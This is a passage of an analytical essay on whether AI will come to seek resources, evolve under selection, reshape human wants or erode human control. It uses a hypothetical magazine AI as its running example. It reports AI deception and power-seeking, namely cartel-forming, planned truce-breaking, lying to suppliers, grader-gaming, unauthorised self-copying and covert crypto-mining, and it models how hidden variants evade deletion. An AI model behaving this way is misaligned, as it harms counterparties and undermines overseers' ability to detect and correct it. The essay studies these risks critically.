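Most of the agents that borrowed credits or broke into systems were trying to finish some other job. But a publisher can make acquiring money the AI's only job, by telling the magazine's AI to keep growing its $5,000. The AI would then seek resources because a person told it to, whether or not training or other goals would have produced that drive. Since 2025 people have given agents similar instructions, mostly as experiments, and published accounts of what happened.

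### Agents in business

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions, which told the AI to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into discounts and bought tungsten cubes from it for well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second attempt, with newer models, better software and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Cash urged Claudius to "build the empire", but approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop mostly stopped losing money anyway, partly because Anthropic made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining failures came from training the models to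 be helpful, so they did business like a friend who wants to be nice. Instructing a model to make money therefore doesn't guarantee a strong drive to make it, because the instruction competes with other tendencies the model learned in training.

Andon Labs, the company that built the shop with Anthropic, has since given agents much more resources. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card, two human employees and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent alone comes to $270,000 over three years, so the shop has to earn most of it. Andon Labs' founders say they expect other people to do this anyway and would rather go first, while monitoring everything Luna does. They say they aren't after retail profits. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business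 Boomed* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona has a lease, a budget and full authority over a café.

Results from a tougher test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, came out in December 2026. In this test, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

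All 15 businesses lost money. One that offered same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. But the businesses ran for only 77 hours, and many human founders would also have lost money under these rules.

*Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a funding pitch by a developer in Poland, describes a smaller, month-long experiment. The developer gave an agent a server, about $21.50 in digital currency, and the job of paying for itself. The agent entered 50 contests for paid work. Although nobody rejected its entries and it came first twice, once against 128 people, it earned only $1.11. The server costs about $10 a day, so the month's earnings would pay for less than three hours.

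### Cartels in a simulated market

Simulations can show how a model behaves once it's good at making money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a simulated vending business for a year, instructs it to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and scores it on the final balance. The simulation includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

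In another version, several models run competing machines and can email one another. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price of $2.15 a drink, then sold at $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus's written reasoning showed that it offered truces it planned to break. It also ignored valid refund requests and lied to suppliers about having cheaper quotes. Without prompting, it tried to build a wholesale business and offered rivals cheap stock if they charged the prices it wanted.

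Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar plan by Claude Fable 5, which saw a chance to profit from a competitor by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, since control over a rival is useful to an agent that wants money. But a model's training also affects what it will do for money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or power-seeking of this kind in Opus 4.8, which had the same aim, although it still fixed prices to some extent.

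Nobody lost real money in these simulations, and telling a model to do whatever it takes encourages it to act ruthlessly. The models may also have treated the simulations as a game. But a publisher in a hurry could easily give a model a similar instruction, and the magazine has real competitors.

### Whose want an acquisitive AI serves

An AI that makes money on the publisher's orders satisfies premise 3, but it may not be doing what the publisher meant. For example, agreeing with two other magazines to raise advertising prices would increase profits but could get the publisher prosecuted. An AI that better understood the publisher's intentions would avoid this mistake, unless the publisher wanted to fix prices.

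An agent that acquires things for one person often acquires them from another, so it can serve its client faithfully and still leave the other person worse off. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled over real goods on people's behalf and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran a secret parallel experiment in which some people had a stronger model than others, and those with the stronger model got better terms.

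It's also hard to say when such an agent has gone too far. If the task is to acquire as much as possible, the magazine's AI could buy every gardening title in the country without exceeding its assignment.

Whether anyone can change the instruction matters more. The publisher owns the magazine's money and can tell the AI to stop making more. By contrast, Conway Research's software, *Automaton*, is meant to be an AI that pays for its own computing, improves itself and makes copies of itself, all without needing a human. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis of Automaton, quotes the project's slogan: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

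Like Wolfram's ownerless bot, such an AI would still get its goal from a person. But if nobody can give it a new prompt, an instruction to make money has much the same effect as a lasting desire.

### Breeding and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI could develop a drive to acquire resources even if nobody asked it to. He thinks natural selection will favour selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals.

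Suppose ten magazines use slightly different versions of an AI. One version is told never to break the law, and another is told not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will probably make more money eventually, and other publishers will copy it. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to repeat this many times, favouring AI that deceives people, seeks power and has weak moral constraints. He also expects companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will lose to their competitors.

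In a reply titled *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, point out that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so many breeds are now meek and obedient. The result of selection depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated. They expect developers to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

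They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. A company could select whichever AI makes the most money, and the result would be domesticated and acquisitive. The comparison with domestication is a good answer to the claim that selection will make AI selfish whatever people want, but it doesn't help if people choose selfish AI.

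Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because regulators demand safety and passengers care about it, since a careless airline could kill them. This comparison works less well when the customer isn't the one who gets hurt. For example, a publisher may gain subscribers by choosing a ruthless AI that harms other people.

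In the vending simulations, Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less, so a buyer who looked only at the bank balance would have preferred a model that lied to suppliers. We can't be sure that honesty reduced its earnings, though, because it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning.

Domestication could also fail if an AI worked out what its breeders were looking for and faked it. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish AI would have a reason to hide its selfishness, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove. But an AI can learn to look good without being selfish. The late snapshot of o3 put its grader's supposed preferences ahead of its developer's without having been bred for selfishness over many generations. Boudry and Friederich can fairly say that this isn't natural selection, and they don't rule out other routes to deceptive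 AI. Still, people choosing which AI to copy may not get the traits they think they are selecting.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on this question in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, describes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, AI variants spread by their own success in an open environment, and people's control erodes. They argue that selection of this kind reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites soon evolved in Tierra, a sealed digital world where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

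They think even the breeder scenario is dangerous. Farmers breed cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help the animals escape, but AI companies select for intelligence, which does help with escaping. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the conclusion that selecting for intelligence will make AI more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control.

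Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for skill, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but have become no harder to control.

The chess example counts only against the claim that more intelligent AI is more likely to try to escape. A chess program's skill is useless outside chess, but an AI that can run a magazine's accounts can use the same skill to hide money in them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are therefore right that selecting for general intelligence weakens control, in the sense that people have to rely more on the AI's goals. Boudry is right that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI a reason to escape, but an order to make as much money as possible might.

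They also disagree about whether anyone controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open model. Social platforms may favour AI that holds people's attention, and criminals may favour AI that gets past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that varied tastes produce varied results, which is why there are so many kinds of dog. If criminals breed harmful AI, he blames the criminals rather than evolution. That seems right, but tastes in business software vary less than tastes in dogs. Nearly every company wants more money, so thousands of separate choices could push AI in the same direction.

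Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* in July that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. Suppose a model does something terrible in one task in a million. A company that tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this, though customers may then give the model ten million tasks a day. Müller and colleagues also argue that there is a trade-off between how useful and how controllable an AI is, and that governments shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

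Boudry responded later that month that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He argued that excessive caution harms people too, and that opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He's right that delay can do harm. But breeding is a less reassuring precedent than he suggests, because a dog doesn't know when a breeder is assessing it, whereas some recent models' outputs include suspicions that they are being tested.

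### A variant that copies itself 5% faster

How much time people would have to respond depends on how quickly AI copies itself. Suppose one agent in a thousand is an acquisitive variant that spends its earnings on running more copies, so it copies itself 5% faster than ordinary agents. After n generations,

ratio of acquisitive to ordinary agents = (1 / 999) × 1.05ⁿ

The variant makes up half the population when 1.05ⁿ reaches 999, which takes about 142 generations. If people choose which agents to copy every three months, this takes about 35 years. If the agents copy themselves every hour, it takes about six days.

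Suppose people find and delete a share r of the acquisitive copies in each generation. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − r), so the variant declines if r is more than about 4.8%. Deleting 4% only delays the halfway point to about 867 generations. Deleting 10% roughly halves the ratio every 12 generations.

People can delete only the copies they find, however. Suppose one acquisitive agent in a thousand is harder to detect, so that people catch 2% of that kind in each generation instead of 10%. The easily caught kind shrinks by 5.5% per generation, while the hidden kind grows by 2.9%. After 81 generations, half of the remaining acquisitive agents are the hidden kind. The campaign still appears successful, because acquisitive agents have fallen from one in a thousand agents to about one in 50,000, and people are catching almost 99% fewer of them. If detection doesn't improve, the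 hidden kind will make up half of the whole population after about 480 generations.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. The hidden variant has to arise before deletion can select for it. Hiding might also make the variant copy itself more slowly. If copying were 3% slower, the hidden variant would gradually die out too.

Something similar can happen when people control the copying. If a company retrains or withdraws every model it catches cheating, it favours both models that don't cheat and models that cheat without getting caught.

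Boudry agrees that AI that copied itself in the wild would be very hard to stamp out. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because security experts have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI could evolve faster than biology suggests, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

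Boudry and Friederich, by contrast, argue that if an intelligent AI designs its successors, its evolution is no longer blind and needn't favour selfishness. But the successors' traits would then depend on what the designer wants. An agent ordered to cover its own costs would have good reason to design successors that make more money.

### Which conditions hold now

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties to look for in deciding whether a system of agents could evolve:

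1. Agents can start new copies of themselves.
2. Copies keep the prompts, memories, tools or code of the originals.
3. Something changes what the copies inherit.
4. Some variants do better than others, for example by making more money.
5. Agents can reach outside systems, such as web browsers and cloud computing.

Most of these conditions already hold somewhere. A computer can copy a prompt or a memory file exactly, and some agents rewrite their own prompts and tools as they work. Selection happens when customers choose agents by the profits they make. Luna has a credit card, and the agents in the December test had browsers and bank accounts.

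The main doubt is about copying. Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have copied themselves in tests, in some cases without permission and by exploiting security flaws. But they don't claim that this copying resulted from evolution, or that a population of AI is already evolving in the wild.

Such a population would also have to pay for its computers, and so far agents can't reliably do that. It could steal computing power instead, much as ROME used its developer's chips to mine cryptocurrency, but the owner would then have a reason to search for the copies. The copies would also have to spread faster than people deleted them. Nobody knows how fast people could find and delete the copies, because they've never had to do it on a large scale.

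Deliberately giving an AI a drive to acquire resources requires only that someone want the money, write the instruction and open an account, and people have already done all of this. For now, their agents are mostly bad at making money, and Andon Labs is watching its agent Luna closely. If an agent made a steady profit, its owner would have a reason to raise its spending limit and watch it less.

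## Whether human wants and human control weaken as AI does more

The magazine's AI might not stop at replacing staff, even if nobody gives it a drive to acquire anything and it does only what the publisher and the editor want. People's wants change, and an AI that writes what they read can help change them. People can also stop making decisions, and then the AI's willingness to obey them matters much less.

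### When a changed want is a worse one

A want can be defined as worse when it results from a change that the person wouldn't endorse if they were informed and free of the AI's influence. Ordinary changes of taste pose problems for each part of this definition.

Being informed is the simplest part. If a reader gives up roses because an article wrongly told her they need weekly spraying, her new want rests on a mistake, whether or not anybody meant to mislead her. But being informed isn't enough, because people can know the facts and still not endorse what they want. A man who bets on his phone every night may know the odds exactly and wish he had never started.

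Endorsement isn't enough either, since another gambler might sincerely defend his habit. But the remaining part, freedom from the influence, would count a good education as harm if we applied it strictly. A teenager might find opera unbearable until a teacher gets her to love it. Before the lessons, she would have been horrified to learn that she'd later spend her Saturdays listening to it. She was free of the teacher's influence then, but she was also badly informed, because she didn't know what it's like to enjoy opera and couldn't have found out without letting somebody influence her.

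A better test may be whether the person would accept what changed her if she knew how it worked. The opera lover can hear exactly what her teacher did and be grateful. A reader who learns that the magazine ran two years of blight stories because worried people renew their subscriptions would probably feel used. The test leaves hard cases, such as an advertisement that everybody recognises as one, but it separates teaching from manipulation fairly well and doesn't count a change as bad merely because an AI caused it.

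### An AI that can change the taste it serves

Developers usually train an AI as if people's preferences stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model without that assumption. In the model, a person's scores for the AI's actions depend on their state of mind, which those actions can change.

Suppose a reader likes calm articles about soil. Each monthly issue of them is worth 5 to her, so ten issues are worth 50. The AI could instead fill the first issue with alarming stories about blight. She gets nothing out of that issue, but it leaves her craving more, so each of the next nine alarming issues is worth 8 to her, for a total of 72. By her old taste, those nine issues would have been worth only 1 each, for a total of 9.

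Whether the AI should reshape her taste depends on how we add up the months:

| How to score the issues | Serve her old taste | Reshape her taste |
|---|---|---|
| By the taste she has each month | 50 | 72 |
| By the taste she ends up with | 50 | 80 |
| By the taste she started with | 50 | 9 |
| By the first month alone | 5 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, the AI scores higher by making her anxious. The second rule gives a higher total than the first because it values the first alarming issue at 8 as well. Video recommenders that learn from clicks come close to the first rule, because people click according to their tastes that day. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training on human preferences to the second rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Either rule can give an AI a reason to change people, even if its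 only goal is the one its developers gave it.

Even the third rule, which looks safer because it counts only her original taste, would give the AI a reason to keep her anxious if she had started out that way, and to make her anxious again if she calmed down on her own. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it, because his original self wanted it.

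Looking only a month ahead protects the reader in this example, because reshaping her taste doesn't produce a higher running total until the third month, when it reaches 16 instead of 15. But looking only a short way ahead also encourages clickbait, which gets attention at first but loses trust over time. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. So developers can't solve the problem just by choosing how far ahead an AI looks.

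Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One judges what happens against how people's tastes would have developed without the AI. That avoids some manipulation, but it also rules out an AI that helps people change for the better, as a therapist might. Another lets the AI act only if the result is better than having no AI by every taste the person might have, old or new. If the magazine would otherwise have gone on printing soil articles, this rule protects the reader, because by her old taste the result scores 9 with the AI and 50 without it. But the rule is so strict that the AI often can't do anything. A developer can also pick one taste as the right one, which is roughly what the definition of a worse want does. Somebody then has to work out what the reader would want if she were informed and free of influence, and she may never have been either.

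We can't tell from the numbers which taste should count. Suppose a reader starts out craving alarm, and the AI gives her one dull issue on soil science, after which she values each calm issue at 8. The figures are the same as before, but most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with identical mathematics can make an objectionable influence look welcome. The reader's old taste should probably count in the first case, because the blight stories frightened her into a craving, and her new one in the second, because the soil issue taught her something. That judgement depends on how the AI changed her, which the scores don't record.

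These are toy examples that assume we know how people's tastes would change. They prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change people's tastes.

### What AI does to opinions and words

An AI can shift people's opinions while it helps them write. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested an autocomplete that favoured one side of a social question. In a survey afterwards, people who had written with it gave answers closer to its side. The questions included the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. The survey came straight after the task, so it can't show how long the shift lasts. An opinion on the death penalty also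 isn't quite a want, although it affects what people ask a government to do.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Drawing partly on logs from 1,291 writing sessions, it found that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and judged and developed the assistant's suggestions. They could still reject a suggestion, but the AI had chosen which ideas they considered.

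*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that AI suggestions could strengthen people's gender stereotypes or reverse them, depending on which way the suggestions leaned. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their minds only about a third of the time. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's writing suggestions when researchers presented the AI as having values.

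AI can also change what people appear to want while their actual wants stay the same. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Each writer then got an AI version and could edit it until it matched their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of these versions, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. Other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. These readers rated the opinions in the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident.

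Most of the writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that the AI might do this, but these people edited its text no more often than people who weren't warned, and liked it about as much. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Training a separate model to pick less distorted versions reduced the problem, but people were then less willing to accept the text.

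This shows that the text people choose is a poor guide to what they want. If the magazine's readers used AI to write to the editor about pesticides, the editor might conclude that they were angrier and surer than they were, and plan the next issue accordingly. It doesn't show that anybody's wants got worse, since many writers may have decided that a clearer paragraph was worth a little exaggeration. It also complicates the question of whether people would accept an influence if they knew about it, because the writers who saw the warning went along with a change that most people in the earlier group had said they'd dislike.

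### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often AI leads people astray in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. AI models read the conversations so that no person saw them. The researchers searched for the AI confirming false beliefs, people handing it their moral judgements, and people handing it personal decisions or messages.

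Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's beliefs, turned up in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that this would still mean about 76,000 cases a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

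Influence can create a risk without causing harm. A doctor, for example, has a lot of influence over a patient and usually uses it well. So Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and in some cases they had acted on it. In about one in 5,600, they had done something that didn't fit their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

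The researchers found no clear case of the AI distorting someone's values, the closest thing in their study to a worsening of human wants. This is only mildly reassuring. They saw one conversation at a time and could recognise such a case only if the person expressed regret before the conversation ended, and someone whose values had really changed might not feel any.

People also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average one. They gave lower ratings when they had come to regret an action, but those who had adopted a false belief were still pleased. Carroll and colleagues worry about this situation because an AI that learns from such ratings could learn to mislead people who enjoy it. The one direct test was less alarming. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to judge how helpful, honest and harmless answers were, and used it to choose among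 answers to 360 requests designed to bring out this kind of behaviour. Choosing by its scores did not make harmful answers much more or less common.

The share of user-rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed over that year, so we can't conclude that Claude's effect on people got worse.

### Losing a skill without losing a want

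Someone can lose a skill and still want what they wanted before. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, but still get where they want to go. On this view, losing a skill takes power away from people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to work out what matters to them or to act on it.

An editor's judgement can weaken without practice. After three years of approving the AI's newsletters, the editor may want honest subject lines as much as ever but no longer notice a misleading one. Making the AI more faithful to the editor's wishes would help, but the editor couldn't easily check that it had worked. Practice, such as putting together one issue a year without the AI, is the remedy for the lost skill, but it wouldn't do much for an editor who had stopped caring about honesty.

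The evidence on skills is thinner than the evidence on opinions. Some people in Sharma's conversations asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, or said they couldn't organise their thoughts without it. But they may have turned to Claude because they were already struggling. The writers in *Reactive Writers* got less practice at coming up with ideas, which could weaken that skill over time. But how they wrote with an assistant doesn't show that they became worse at writing without one.

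### How control could pass to AI that doesn't seek it

People could lose control even if they kept both their wants and their skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems have also always needed people to run them, so they would have broken down if they had served people's interests too badly.

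When the magazine had a human staff, a publisher who wanted to print a pesticide company's propaganda as news needed a writer willing to write it. The writer might have refused or told a rival paper. This safeguard, which nobody had designed, disappeared when the publisher replaced the staff with an AI that follows the publisher's instructions.

The same thing could happen to a government on a much larger scale. It needs taxes from people's work, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies' profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens and often listens to them less. If AI also did the work of the police, an unpopular government would have less to fear from protests.

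This could happen even if no AI wants power. Each publisher replaces its staff because its rivals have, each ministry does so because the AI is quicker, and every AI may follow its instructions perfectly. All four stated premises of the reassuring argument could stay true. The unstated fifth premise would fail, because people would have made a series of individually sensible decisions to ask AI for much more than labour.

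A government could tax AI companies and share out the money to make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They accept that people might be richer than they are now, at least for a while. But they worry that people would have no way to insist on staying rich if land and energy began to go to other uses.

The argument is most convincing about companies, which can go bankrupt if they fall behind. A country that adopts AI slowly may become relatively poorer and weaker, but it won't usually disappear, so it has more time to change its policy. A government that needs its citizens less also won't necessarily ignore them. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, although it has always needed its people to work.

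Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at AI companies. Estep accepts that today's language models have no lasting goals of their own and serve their users' goals. But people already do for AI most of what Omohundro and Bostrom expected an AI to do for itself. AI companies protect their models from attack, stop rivals from copying them, raise money, buy chips and build more capable versions. They do this for their own reasons, then hand over more of the work as the AI gets better at it, as Anthropic has done with its code. Estep compares this to a car with two sets of controls, where the software learns from everything the human driver does and gradually takes over until the human's pedals no longer work.

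The first half of this is plainly true. If the magazine's AI needs a larger budget, the publisher will find the money without the AI having to want it. Estep also claims that the AI itself will eventually acquire the tendency to seek resources and protection, which is much less certain. A purchasing clerk can order computer chips all day without wanting any, and stops if the company cancels the order. An AI might be the same, or it might pick up the tendency from its training, and Estep has no experiment to show which. People could lose control either way, because if nobody at the company can follow what the AI is doing, they won't know which order to cancel.

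Estep recommends that governments regulate both what AI companies' models do and how the companies hand over decisions, which seems sensible. Estep also wants people to merge with AI, and the major AI systems to merge with one another so that they stop competing for resources. Merging the AI systems would remove a useful protection, because a publisher who distrusts one company's AI can now switch to another's.

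### Who can still refuse

People may not let any of this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the pressures that counteract it. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance like this because many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals who know how to organise. They may even act before AI can replace them, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

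Jedlička is right that this is missing. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly answer that companies will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They mention the tobacco industry, which did so for decades. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so the example also counts against their argument.

But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The studios had to negotiate with their writers because they couldn't make films without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power. The loom breakers failed to get rid of the looms. So writers who demand rules while a magazine still needs their work have a much better chance of success than writers who wait.

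Owners and voters are in a stronger position because their power doesn't come directly from their work. The publisher can cancel the AI's contract even if nobody at the magazine can still write. Cancelling would put the magazine at a disadvantage to competitors that keep using AI, but a law that applied to every magazine would remove most of that disadvantage, and voters can demand one. AI companies have also held back models voluntarily. But the right to refuse is only useful to people who can tell when to use it. A publisher who gets all their information about the magazine from the AI that runs it may see no reason to cancel its contract.

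Resistance will also differ from place to place. Jedlička thinks the European Union's worker protections could soften the effects there, and doubts that the whole world would lose control in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries compete too, especially over weapons. Jedlička also expects people whose incomes depend on AI to defend it against people it has displaced, so refusing AI could mean a long political fight between groups of people.

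Another reply is that technology has always changed what people want, and that people have remained in charge. In *Becoming human in the age of AI* (2026), the archaeologist Anders Högberg describes how human minds have developed along with tools for about 3.3 million years. A blind man's stick becomes part of how he perceives the street, and hunting with bows may have required new powers of attention. On this view, there was never a fixed set of human wants for AI to spoil. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every change in what people want is a loss.

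It's a weaker answer to the worry about control, and Högberg doesn't offer it as one, since he calls the outcome with AI unpredictable. Earlier tools changed what people wanted, but people still had to run things. The printing press helped spread the Reformation, and many Europeans came to want a different kind of church. But people had to write the pamphlets, and a printer who disliked one could refuse to print it.
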